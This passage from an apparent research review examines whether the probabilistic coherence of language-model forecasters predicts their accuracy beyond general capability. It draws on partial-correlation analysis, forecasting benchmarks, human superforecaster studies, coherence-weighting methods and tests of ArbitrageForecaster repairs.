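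Stability is least informative where models have learned a mistake. On the statistics questions, where stability did little better than chance, Wu and colleagues found a cluster that models answered consistently but wrongly. The same could happen in forecasting if a model's training data repeated a misleading poll many times. The model might give the poll's leader an 80% chance of winning in every wording and a 20% chance of not winning, so checking paraphrases or negations would not reveal the error.

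## Is the correlation just general capability?

Stronger language models do better at most things, including forecasting and answering related questions consistently. Coherence scores could therefore correlate with later accuracy only because both reflect general capability, meaning how well a model does across many unrelated benchmarks. Paleka and colleagues concede that this explains part of their correlation.

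If general capability explained the whole correlation, a coherence score would still rank a strong new model above a weak old one, but so would any public leaderboard. The score would not help in choosing between two prompts for the same model, or between two models of the same generation, because capability would be about equal in both cases.

### MMLU as a rival predictor

For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with error rates on the college-level questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. For each forecaster, they used the error rate of the closest available match. The correlation was 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. The combined coherence scores correlated more strongly with Brier scores on both sets, though the arbitrage score's correlation on market questions was only slightly higher, at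 0.62.

The margins of error are large. Calculated the same way as for the coherence scores, the 95% interval for MMLU's correlation runs from about 0.03 to 0.84 on market questions and from −0.25 to 0.78 on news questions. With 14 forecasters, a lead of 0.62 over 0.55 therefore means very little.

Even a clear lead would not answer the objection, because the two predictors could overlap. The relevant quantity is the partial correlation, the correlation that remains between coherence and Brier scores after holding MMLU fixed. If c is the coherence score, b the Brier score and m the MMLU error rate, it is

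r(c,b | m) = [r(c,b) − r(c,m) × r(b,m)] / √[(1 − r(c,m)²)(1 − r(b,m)²)]

The paper gives r(c,b) and r(b,m) but not r(c,m), the correlation between coherence and MMLU, so I assume a value of 0.5. For the combined arbitrage score on market questions, the numerator is then 0.62 − 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.345 and the denominator is √(0.75 × 0.6975) = 0.723, so the partial correlation is about 0.48. If r(c,m) is 0.8 instead, the partial correlation is about 0.36. Anyone could calculate the real r(c,m) from the released forecasts.

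| Combined score | Correlation with Brier score | MMLU's correlation with Brier score | Partial, assuming r(c,m) = 0.5 | Partial, assuming r(c,m) = 0.8 | Lowest possible partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage, market | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Frequentist, market | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Arbitrage, news | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Frequentist, news | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

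The last column gives the lowest possible partial correlation for any value of r(c,m), the correlation between coherence and MMLU. When coherence correlates with the Brier score more strongly than MMLU does, this minimum is √[(r(c,b)² − r(b,m)²) / (1 − r(b,m)²)]. It is above zero in all four cases, so MMLU cannot account for the whole correlation in any of them.

Sampling error is a bigger problem than the missing value. With 14 forecasters, the 95% interval is about −0.10 to 0.81 for a partial correlation of 0.48, and about −0.24 to 0.76 for one of 0.36. Both intervals include zero, and counting the 14 forecasters as nine models would widen them.

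### Why a noisy measure controls too little

Controlling for MMLU does not fully control for capability, because two models with the same score can still differ in capability, and that difference can affect both their coherence and their accuracy.

Controlling for MMLU can leave a partial correlation between coherence and accuracy even if general capability is the only link between them. If each correlates 0.787 with capability, their correlation with each other is 0.787², or 0.62, which matches the observed figure for the combined arbitrage score on market questions. If MMLU correlates 0.70 with capability, its correlation with the Brier score is 0.787 × 0.70, or 0.55, which also matches the observed figure. The partial correlation is then (0.62 − 0.55²) / (1 − 0.55²), or about 0.46, although coherence adds nothing to capability. Even with a better exam that correlated 0.9 with capability,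 it would still be about 0.24.

One would expect the partial correlations of 0.36 and 0.48 whether coherence only reflects general capability or also carries extra information, so the MMLU comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

MMLU is probably a noisy measure here, because the scores belong to approximations of the forecasters and error rates on multiple-choice questions discard information. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) reports that, for most benchmarks and model families, the amount of computation used in training correlated most strongly with the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct choice. The correlation was lower for the plain probability and lowest for accuracy, which, like an MMLU error rate, records only whether the model chose correctly.

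### What COND's 0.92 would require

COND, the simplest check on conditional probabilities, had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on market questions. If capability alone produced that correlation, 0.92 would be the product of capability's correlations with COND and with the Brier score. Neither can exceed 1, so both would have to be at least 0.92. If they were equal, each would be about 0.96.

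A true correlation of 0.92 between general capability and Brier accuracy would be very high, because Brier scores also depend on when a model's training data end and on chance in how a few hundred questions turned out. Other evidence, discussed below, puts the correlation nearer 0.7. If the true correlation were 0.92, a capability measure that correlated 0.68 with accuracy could correlate at most about 0.74 with true capability.

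This argument depends on the true correlation being close to 0.92. The lower end of the corrected interval for COND was 0.55, or about 0.27 on the pessimistic count. If the true correlation were 0.70, capability would need a correlation of only about 0.84 with each quantity to explain it, which is much more plausible.

If the 0.92 correlation is roughly right, something narrower than general capability probably contributes to it. One candidate is how much a model hedges, which could differ between equally capable models because their developers trained them to express doubt differently.

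### Stronger measures of capability

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, allows a comparison with better measures than MMLU. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) used it to ask 17 models about events that had not yet happened, so no answer could be in the training data. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came from roughly the same generation as those in the 2024 coherence test.

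The models' Brier scores had a correlation of −0.68 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A rating 100 points higher went with a Brier score about 0.03 lower, and lower Brier scores are better. The correlation between Brier score and the logarithm of the computation used in training was −0.67, but the reported p-value of 0.046 implies that it was calculated from only about nine models.

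A model's popularity rating and estimated training compute, like its coherence score, are available before any question resolves. Their correlations with Brier accuracy are in the same range as those of the combined coherence scores (0.49 to 0.85), although the questions and models were different. On this evidence, nobody has shown that a coherence score beats a popularity rating at picking the better forecaster.

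The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.68 between this score and accuracy on ForecastBench across 23 models, the same as for Chatbot Arena.

Assuming this figure also holds for the forecasters in the 2024 coherence test, the table gives the correlation between coherence and capability that would be enough to fully explain each combined score.

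| Combined score | Correlation with Brier score | Coherence–capability correlation that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage, news | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Arbitrage, market | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Frequentist, news | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Frequentist, market | 0.85 | impossible (above 1) |

If MMLU is the measure of capability, capability alone can't explain the correlation in any of the four rows. With a better measure, it is a plausible explanation for the first row and a conceivable one for the second. The other two remain hard to explain by capability alone, though the true correlation behind each of these figures could easily be lower.

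Capability and coherence do not always rise together. On news questions in the 2024 test, o1-mini, the more capable model, was about twice as incoherent as GPT-4o-mini. One pair of models is too little to estimate the correlation between capability and coherence, but it makes a value like 0.97 look unlikely.

### Forecasting in a world no model has read about

Lee and colleagues also built a test in which training data cannot help. They ran games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, research technologies and fight. Models read a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and answered questions about later turns, such as whether a civilisation would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The researchers then continued the game and scored the answers immediately.

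Across 31 models and 4,655 yes/no questions, the rank correlation between the Epoch index and accuracy was 0.48. It was strongest for questions about turn 90, at 0.63. It fell to 0.29 for turn 210 and rose to 0.56 for turn 270.

Thirty of the models also had Brier scores from ForecastBench's questions about real data series. These correlated 0.43 with accuracy in the game, about as strongly as the general capability index did. Putting these figures into the partial-correlation formula, with 0.68 for the correlation between the index and ForecastBench, gives a correlation of about 0.16 between the two forecasting tests after controlling for the index, or about 0.35 for turn 90 alone. These estimates are rough because the three correlations come from slightly different sets of models. Still, they suggest that a partial correlation of 0.36 would be a good result for a coherence score, since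 even one forecasting test predicts little about another beyond general capability.

The game is a limited guide to real forecasting because its opponents follow fixed rules and the models were not good at it. Among nine models the researchers examined closely, Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, so at least one did worse than always answering 50%.

Greater capability may even make forecasts worse on some questions. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which uses questions from the same game, claims in its subtitle that more capable models make worse forecasts when it matters most. Lee and colleagues report its finding that, on the longest-range questions about civilisations' treasuries, about half the outcomes, rather than a tenth, fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile. If stronger models are worse at anticipating disasters, a coherence score that only tracked capability would favour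 the worse forecasters on those questions.

### Training cutoffs

A model's training cutoff changes its Brier score without changing its skill. Suppose the favourite in a July by-election has a true 10% chance of losing, and two equally skilled models forecast the result. One has training data up to April and puts the chance of a loss at 15%. The other has data only up to the previous October, before the polls moved, and puts it at 35%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.0925 and 0.1525. The gap of 0.06 is about as wide as the full range of forecasters' scores on market questions in the 2024 test. Both models can still be perfectly coherent, with the first giving the favourite an 85% chance of winning and the second 65%.

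Differences in models' training cutoffs weaken the correlation between coherence and Brier scores when they vary independently of coherence. For example, if cutoffs accounted for a third of the variance in Brier scores, a correlation of 0.80 among models with the same cutoff would drop to about 0.65 across models with different cutoffs.

Training cutoffs can also inflate the correlation, because newer models tend to have later cutoffs and may be more coherent for unrelated reasons. If cutoff date had a correlation of 0.6 with both coherence and accuracy, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.36 between them. For example, in the benchmark in FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on both consistency and accuracy, and its training data run closer to the dates of the questions than any other agent's. FutureSearch tested whether the model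 had seen the outcomes and found no sign of it, but fresher background knowledge can help a model even if it hasn't seen any outcomes.

Correcting for cutoffs is hard because, as Karger and colleagues point out, developers usually estimate the date from the first stage of training, and later stages can add newer information. Giving every model the same news articles might reduce the differences, but in the first round of ForecastBench, access to recent news did not improve the models' scores. The Freeciv games avoid the problem because knowing recent news doesn't help a model predict events in a world that the researchers generated.

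### Where coherence and capability come apart

None of the three comparisons across forecasters (Paleka and colleagues, Andrews and Sarkar, and FutureSearch) reports a correlation between coherence and accuracy after controlling for capability, but two contain some evidence on the question.

The coherence ranking in *Dutch Books for Language Models* does not look like a ranking by general capability. GPT-OSS-120B, from August 2025, ranked first, ahead of all five Claude models and all three GPT-5.6 models. These include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in 2026 and are almost certainly more capable in general. Mistral Small 3.2, a small model, came last, which is what we would expect if coherence did follow capability.

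GPT-OSS-120B, which ranked first on coherence, must also have been fairly accurate. A rank correlation of 0.9143 across fifteen models means that the squared differences between their coherence and accuracy ranks add up to 48. If GPT-OSS-120B had ranked eighth on accuracy, its squared difference alone would have been 49, so it must have ranked seventh or better. That leaves at least eight models below it. Only six of the other models were neither Claude nor GPT-5.6, so it beat at least two of the eight Claude and GPT-5.6 models on Brier score.

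So general capability is a poor explanation for the top of that ranking. More likely, forecasters do well on the task by carefully counting past returns. That would be a real link between coherence and accuracy, but it may not extend to questions about elections or wars, which have no past returns to count.

FutureSearch's measure has the opposite weakness, because capability directly affects the score. The company says that its agents rarely break the basic rules of probability, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) similarly found that most models handle mutually exclusive and nested events correctly. FutureSearch therefore has a language model look for sets of forecasts that are logically consistent but implausible. In FutureSearch's example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria, which implies that Austria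 would be a target in seven of eight such invasions. The reviewing model revises such forecasts, and the consistency score is the average size of its revisions, in percentage points.

The reviewer has to know something about Russia and Austria to see that Austria is an unlikely target. The score therefore partly measures how much an agent disagrees with a well-informed model, and a more accurate agent will usually disagree with it less. That could make the score more useful for choosing a forecaster, but it makes the rank correlation of 0.85 weaker evidence that coherence itself predicts accuracy.

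### A test that would settle it

The cleanest test would compare many forecasters with the same capability and training cutoff. Researchers could build them from one open model by varying the prompt, the length of its reasoning and the last stage of its training. General capability would be nearly constant, so a correlation between coherence and Brier scores would have to come from something else. Andrews and Sarkar have already done part of this by asking GPT-OSS-120B the same questions under many prompts. They know how each stock moved, so they could also compute a Brier score for each prompt and compare it with the incoherence they reported.

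Comparing equally capable forecasters leaves little difference in accuracy for coherence to predict. On FutureSearch's benchmark, the agents ranked second to fifth had Brier scores within 0.004 of one another, and 1,430 questions were too few to tell them apart. The number of questions needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference in scores, so detecting half the difference takes about four times as many questions.

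A second test would keep models of different strengths and fit a regression:

Brier score = a + b₁ × coherence score + b₂ × capability + b₃ × training cutoff

If coherence only re-measures capability, b₁, the coefficient on coherence, should be close to zero when the regression controls for a good measure of capability. A noisy measure would leave b₁ above zero anyway, so researchers should build a capability index from many benchmarks and check whether b₁ shrinks as they add more. Also controlling for the average distance of a forecaster's answers from 50% would show whether coherence does more than detect hedging.

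Answering this question requires a much larger sample than any study has used so far. The 2024 test had nine models, but researchers would need about 33 independent forecasters to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.48, and about 60 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.36.

They would also need to test the regression on models they had not used to fit it. Extra predictors always improve the fit to the data at hand, and with 14 forecasters, three predictors made of random numbers would explain about 23% of the variance on average. The researchers should check whether coherence and capability together predict the Brier scores of new models better than capability does alone. They should hold out whole families at a time, since a regression fitted on one Claude model already contains some information about the next.

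ForecastBench already collects much of what this would require. In its original design, half of the 1,000 questions in each round pair two other questions from the same round and ask for the probability of every combination, such as "A and B" and "A but not B". The models also forecast A and B separately, so P(A) should equal P(A and B) + P(A but not B). This rule has the same form as the BUT check, which was one of the better predictors on news questions in the 2024 test. The Forecasting Research Institute now adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty, which helps when models join at different times. It estimates that it needs about 50 days of forecasts to measure a model reliably.

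These forecasts have two problems as a test of coherence. If a model gets all the combinations in one query, it can make their probabilities add up without any insight into the events, as GPT-OSS-120B did when it got all 14 stock questions together. The pairs are also drawn from the same source without regard to whether the events are related, and a model can handle two unrelated events by multiplying their probabilities. Asking about pairs of closely related events in separate sessions would be a harder and fairer test.

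## Coherence and accuracy in human forecasters

Psychologists have measured coherence, reasoning ability and forecasting accuracy in the same people, with samples of up to several hundred. The studies of language models include at most fifteen forecasters and do not control for general capability, so research on people can help show whether coherence predicts accuracy beyond general ability.

### A questionnaire for coherence

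Forecasting tournaments often provide no way to measure coherence. The Good Judgment Project, the research tournament that first identified superforecasters, used software that forced each person's probabilities for a question to add up to 100%. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superforecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) therefore measured coherence separately, with a questionnaire called the Coherence Forecasting Scale.

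The scale tests whether people understand and apply the rules of probability. Ho and Budescu (2020) describe an early version with five kinds of item. Two covered events with two or three possible outcomes, whose probabilities must add up to 100%. The other three covered time, distance and ranges of values, where an event must be at least as likely to fall within a wider window as within a narrower one inside it. For example, a strike by December is at least as likely as a strike by June. People who retook the test a week later got similar scores, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.76.

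In all three tournaments that Ho and colleagues studied, people with higher scores on the scale made more accurate forecasts. These scores explained more of the differences in accuracy than any other trait the researchers measured. Among 243 users of the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, Ho and Budescu found a correlation of 0.41 between coherence and accuracy. The 95% interval is about 0.30 to 0.51, far narrower than any interval for language models.

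*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews research on what predicts forecasting skill. The table gives correlations from one study in which people forecast 11 events. In every row, people with better test scores tended to have better Brier scores.

| Test | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Coherence Forecasting Scale, 18 items | 0.50 |
| Coherence Forecasting Scale, 9 items | 0.39 |
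| Number series (find the missing number) | 0.34 |
| Berlin numeracy (short mathematical problems) | 0.28 |
| Cognitive reflection (puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong) | 0.28 |
| Self-rated numeracy | 0.20 |

These correlations are high for a test that needs no outcomes, as the median for such measures across the 16 papers in the review was 0.20. The review gives two different sample sizes, 175 and 75 people, so the interval around 0.50 is 0.38 to 0.60 if the first is correct and 0.31 to 0.65 if the second is.

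The 18-item scale must add some predictive information to each of the other tests individually. By the formula for the lowest possible partial correlation, its correlation with accuracy after controlling for number series is at least 0.39, however closely the two tests are related. But number series is a short test and so a noisy measure of intelligence, and MMLU poses the same problem for language models. A fairer comparison would combine the three reasoning tests. If they correlate with one another about as much as similar tests did in the Good Judgment Project (roughly 0.3), the combination would have a correlation of about 0.41 with accuracy. After controlling for that combination, the 18-item scale would still have a correlation of at least 0.31 with accuracy, but the 9-item version might add nothing.

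### Traits against track records

Tournament organisers have no past results for new participants, a difficulty computer scientists call the cold start problem. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied how quickly past results become a better predictor of accuracy than tests taken beforehand. They used data from two seasons of a US government tournament, with 326 volunteers in the first and 547 paid online workers in the second. Intelligence tests predicted accuracy in both seasons, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.30. These tests were useful while few questions had resolved, but past accuracy became the better predictor as results came in.

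By a rough calculation, a forecaster's accuracy on five or six resolved questions would predict later accuracy as well as the 18-item coherence scale did. This estimate applies the standard formula for how reliability grows with test length to the Good Judgment Project, where people's accuracy on one random half of their questions (about 21 on average) had a correlation of 0.74 with their accuracy on the other half. It would take more questions where accuracy is less stable, as in the tournament that Himmelstein and colleagues studied, where the correlation between two sets of questions was 0.36 in the first season and 0.54 in the second. A coherence test is therefore most useful when few or no questions have resolved.

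The Forecasting Research Institute has since looked for the short tasks that best identify skill. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, first released in 2024) describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, and two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile.

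Tasks measuring sensitivity to base rates (how common events are in general) and Bayesian reasoning (updating a probability on new evidence) predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for traditional intelligence tests. Both are closely related to coherence, because Bayes' rule is itself a coherence rule. It relates the same probabilities as the COND check, which had the highest correlation with Brier scores in the 2024 test of language models.

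But the 75% is for the whole test, which also includes real forecasting questions that can't be scored until they resolve. In an earlier version, the whole test explained a little over 60% of the variance, and the cognitive tasks alone explained roughly 40%. The lower figure is the relevant one for a score that must be available before any question resolves.

### Are superforecasters more coherent?

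Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, tested whether people known to forecast accurately were also coherent. They gave one survey to 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters from the same tournaments and 92 undergraduates who had never entered one. They gave a second survey to 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates.

One task was a spy game. Players intercept a message in the Alpha cipher, sent at low frequency, and must work out whether the Red or the Blue team sent it. They may look at two of four records, each of which shows how often one team uses one cipher or one frequency. The useful pair covers the same feature for both teams, because knowing that Red uses the Alpha cipher 80% of the time doesn't help identify the sender unless the player also knows how often Blue uses it. In other tasks, people had to update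 probabilities with Bayes' rule or decide whether a medical test was worth running.

The superforecasters did as well as or better than the other two groups on the tests of coherence. This supports a link between coherence and accuracy, but the groups also differed in many other ways. Superforecasters had higher intelligence scores than the average forecaster and had worked in teams that shared information, while the regular forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability.

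Even if most superforecasters pass a coherence test, most people who pass it may not be superforecasters. Superforecasters are the top 2% of participants. Suppose 80% of them pass the test and only 20% of everyone else does. Of 1,000 participants, 16 superforecasters and 196 others would pass, so fewer than 8% of those who pass would be superforecasters. Choosing forecasters this way would still raise the average quality of the group.

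### Giving coherent people more weight

Coherence can also improve a group's forecast, which is usually a simple average of its members' forecasts. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked each person some extra, related questions. They used the answers first to repair incoherence in that person's forecasts and then to decide how much weight to give them.

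In their experiments, 58 students gave probabilities for statements on 60 general-knowledge topics. For the first person to walk on the moon, the statements were that it was Neil Armstrong, that it was not Armstrong, that it was Buzz Aldrin, and that it was one of the two. Since it cannot have been both, coherent probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin must add up to the probability that it was one of the two.

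Here is how the method works with three invented people.

| | Armstrong | Aldrin | Either | Repaired answers | Distance moved | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 5% | 100% | 95%, 5%, 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 60% | 10% | 100% | 70%, 20%, 90% | 0.173 | 0.177 |
| Cal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33%, 33%, 67% | 0.289 | 0.056 |

1. Each person answers all three questions.
2. The organiser replaces each set of answers with the nearest coherent set. Ben's first two answers fall 30 points short of the third, so each of his answers moves by 10 points.
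3. The distance moved, ι, is the person's incoherence. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
4. Each person gets a weight that shrinks as ι grows. The weights here are e^(−10ι). Karvetski and colleagues used a different formula, which gives the least coherent person a weight of zero.
5. The group forecast is the weighted average of the repaired answers.

A simple average of the original answers gives Armstrong 68%, and the weighted average of the repaired answers gives him 89%. The squared error summed over the three statements falls from 0.175 to 0.021.

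### How much of the gain comes from weighting

In this example, almost all the gain comes from the weights. The simple average of the repaired answers has a summed squared error of 0.174, compared with 0.175 for the original answers. Ben's probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin add up to too little and Cal's to too much, so their violations mostly cancel in the average and leave little to repair. The same will happen in any group whose members err in different directions, but if they all err in the same direction, the average keeps the violation and repair helps more.

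Karvetski and colleagues reported in 2013 that repair and weighting together improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average. Collins, Mandel and colleagues later isolated the effect of weighting in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. They reanalysed the same data, repaired everyone's answers, and then compared weighted and unweighted averages of the repaired answers. Weighting alone cut the error by up to 21.4%. Subtracting this figure from 30% does not give the effect of repair, because the 2013 paper used the Brier score and the later one used the average absolute error, but weighting still seems to matter a great deal.

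Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, compared coherence repair with coherence weighting on forecasts and on events with known probabilities. Repair always improved accuracy, as the theorem requires. The gain from weighting varied with the formula and with how the researchers asked for the probabilities, and it was larger on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones.

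Collins and colleagues also found that most of the gain from weighting disappeared when they set the weights from a person's coherence on the other 59 topics instead of the topic in question. This kind of coherence reflects knowledge of a subject rather than a general skill. Someone who knows who first walked on the moon will answer all the questions about it coherently, but that is little evidence of what they know about another topic.

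Coherence better predicted accuracy on other questions in a second task, in which 2,858 people calculated probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics they were given. Anyone who applied Bayes' rule correctly got every answer right, so the skill carried over between questions. Weighting answers by coherence on the same questions cut the error by up to 38.0%. Forecasting probably lies between the two tasks, since it requires both subject knowledge and the ability to combine probabilities.

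The turtle task also showed how the method can fail. Four people answered 50% to every question, which happened to be coherent on some of them, so the most severe weighting formulas gave these people a great deal of influence. Groups of 100 were more likely than groups of 25 to include one of the four, and therefore did slightly worse.

Coherence weighting isn't always the best way to combine forecasts. In *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation* (2021), Ho tested many methods on two groups of forecasters. Keeping only the most coherent forecasters beat every other method based on differences between people, including weighting by numeracy. A purely statistical method did better still, although the results of such methods varied more.

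### The sceptical case

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, argue that coherence is a poor general standard of rationality. They searched for evidence that incoherence leaves people worse off. In theory, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will keep paying to swap one for another indefinitely. None of the 107 articles they found showed a real person doing this. They also searched for work on preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. Only four of the 1,036 articles returned tested whether reversals cost people money, and in those four people quickly learned to avoid them or at least lost less. In one, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of trading.

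Arkes and colleagues also point out that coherent beliefs can be disastrous. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and assigns 1% to the opposite is coherent. By one estimate, a similar belief in the South African government led to about 330,000 deaths by delaying treatment. Someone who assigns 99.9% to HIV being the cause and 1% to the opposite is incoherent but almost exactly right.

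These arguments are strong against the idea that coherence is enough for good judgment, but weaker against using it as a predictor. Most of the evidence on the harm from incoherence comes from choices between gambles, not from forecasts, and a violation that does almost no harm itself can still be a sign that a person knows little. The theorem on Brier scores also implies that the direct harm is usually small.

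Studies that found no link between coherence and accuracy are a more direct challenge. *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016) reports that result from a survey of economists about PSA screening, a blood test for prostate cancer. Berg and colleagues suggest that consistency may matter little where people are rewarded for accuracy. But economists probably differ less in their grasp of probability than members of the general public do, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Atanasov and Himmelstein illustrate this with an imaginary tournament that admits only people with an IQ above 140, where IQ would probably predict little.

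George Wright and co-authors also found no consistent correlation in several studies from 1987 to 1994. Collins and colleagues reply that those studies had too few people to detect one. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 people. The studies also squared each error in the accuracy score but averaged violations with their signs in the coherence score, so someone whose probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 110% on one topic and 90% on the next would count as perfectly coherent.

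### What carries over to language models

In studies of people, more coherent forecasters are more accurate, and the best evidence suggests that reasoning ability explains only part of this link. The correlations of 0.41 and 0.50 look lower than most of those for the combined scores of language models in the 2024 test (0.49 to 0.85), but the 0.50 is based on accuracy on only 11 questions. If those questions were as reliable as the Good Judgment Project's, that correlation would rise to about 0.65 with enough questions.

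The human results also fit the explanation that the better checks detect forecasters who hedge towards 50%. The rule about Armstrong and Aldrin has the same form as the BUT check, which predicted accuracy well on news questions. Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they ignored the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, because people who write 50% to mean "I don't know" always pass it. The NEGATION check, which tests the same rule, was one of the worst predictors of models' accuracy on news questions.

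Coherence weighting also worked better when students answered questions on all the other topics before returning to a related one. They could hardly remember their earlier answers, so those who stayed coherent mostly did so because they knew the facts. Models that answer each question in a separate session are an extreme case of this.

The questionnaire itself probably wouldn't work for AI models. It separates people who understand the rules of probability from people who don't, and even on Good Judgment Open the average score was already 0.88. Current models rarely break the basic rules when they can see them, so most would probably score near the maximum, and their scores would do little to rank them. Models may also have read published questions during training. Ho used templates to generate new versions automatically, and the same technique could produce questions that models haven't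 seen.

Weighting forecasts by coherence is riskier with models than with people, because models can share training data. Suppose three models were trained on the same outdated article about a treaty and coherently give it an 80% chance of ratification, while two others have fresher information and give it 40%, with small coherence violations. Coherence weighting would pull the average closer to 80% than equal weighting would. Three people who reached 80% separately would be much better evidence than three models that got it from one article.

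## Does making a forecaster more coherent make it more accurate?

A correlation between coherence and accuracy does not show that making a forecaster more coherent will make it more accurate. A change that affects only coherence should lower the Brier score if coherence helps to cause accuracy, but should leave the score about the same if coherence only reflects what the forecaster knows. Coherence weighting has improved group forecasts in people, but it mostly changes how much each person's forecast counts, so it does not show whether making an individual forecaster more coherent improves accuracy. The direct test is to make one forecaster more coherent and compare its Brier scores before and after.

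### A program that repairs a forecaster's answers

Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that runs on top of an existing forecaster. Suppose a user asks it, "Will the bill pass by June?"

1. The program writes a related question for one chosen check. For NEGATION, this is "Will the bill fail to pass by June?"
2. It puts both questions to the underlying model in separate queries.
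3. It calculates the prices to which the trader in the arbitrage metric would move the two answers. These prices are coherent with each other.
4. It returns the new price for the original question and discards the other one.

If the model gives 60% to both questions, the program returns 50%. It can also run several checks in a row, giving the running answer more weight at each step so that the last check does not count for more than the first.

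The repaired forecaster can still be incoherent on the very check that the program uses. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. When a user asks the first question, the program combines the first two forecasts and returns about 55%. When a user asks the second, it combines the second and third forecasts and returns about 65%. The remedy is to run the program on its own output. A second round, called depth 2, combines the 55% and the 65% and returns about 60% for the first question. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the answers converge as the depth grows, the violation on that check shrinks to zero.

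Repairing a forecast with all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question at depth 1 and 49⁴, or nearly six million, at depth 4. Even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini, the researchers estimated the cost per question at about 2 cents for depth 1 and $2,500 for depth 4. They therefore tested only NEGATION, PARAPHRASE, the two together, and EXPEVIDENCE, with up to four rounds of each. Each round of EXPEVIDENCE adds a new related event as evidence.

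### What the repairs did to GPT-4o-mini

The table gives average violations on the arbitrage metric for news questions. Lower is better in every column.

| Repair | NEGATION | PARAPHRASE | EXPEVIDENCE | COND | All ten combined | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| NEGATION, 1 round | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.085 | 0.036 | 0.204 |
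| NEGATION, 4 rounds | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| PARAPHRASE, 1 round | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.028 | 0.176 |
| PARAPHRASE, 4 rounds | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Both, 4 rounds | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| EXPEVIDENCE, 1 round | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.172 |
| EXPEVIDENCE, 4 rounds | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

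Each repair reduced the kind of incoherence it targeted. Four rounds of NEGATION cut the share of failing pairs from 43% to 9%, but the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201 and violations of COND more than doubled. PARAPHRASE and EXPEVIDENCE improved the Brier score slightly, almost entirely in the first round, although coherence kept improving in later rounds. The researchers report no margins of error for these scores, so the smaller differences may be chance.

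Paleka and colleagues expected EXPEVIDENCE to help on every check because it makes the forecaster consider a second, relevant event. The average violation did fall on all ten checks, but they do not think the evidence is clear. They suggest comparing this repair with a model that thinks about the same related questions before it answers. If that model improved as much, the repair's arithmetic would add nothing.

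Across the unrepaired forecaster and its sixteen repaired versions, the Brier score has a correlation of about 0.84 with the combined coherence score, but about −0.87 with the NEGATION score alone. Repairing NEGATION produced an excellent NEGATION score while the forecasts got worse. The combined score still tracked accuracy because most of its ten checks were not targets of the repair, and several of them worsened along with the forecasts. However, all seventeen versions share one underlying model, and the rounds of a single repair are nearly copies of one another, so this is closer to five data points than to seventeen.

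### Why the theorem did not protect the Brier score

A repair can worsen the Brier score by 0.019 without contradicting the dominance theorem, because the theorem covers the whole tuple and the program returns only one answer from it. The trader's prices also guarantee a better total on the logarithmic score, not on the Brier score.

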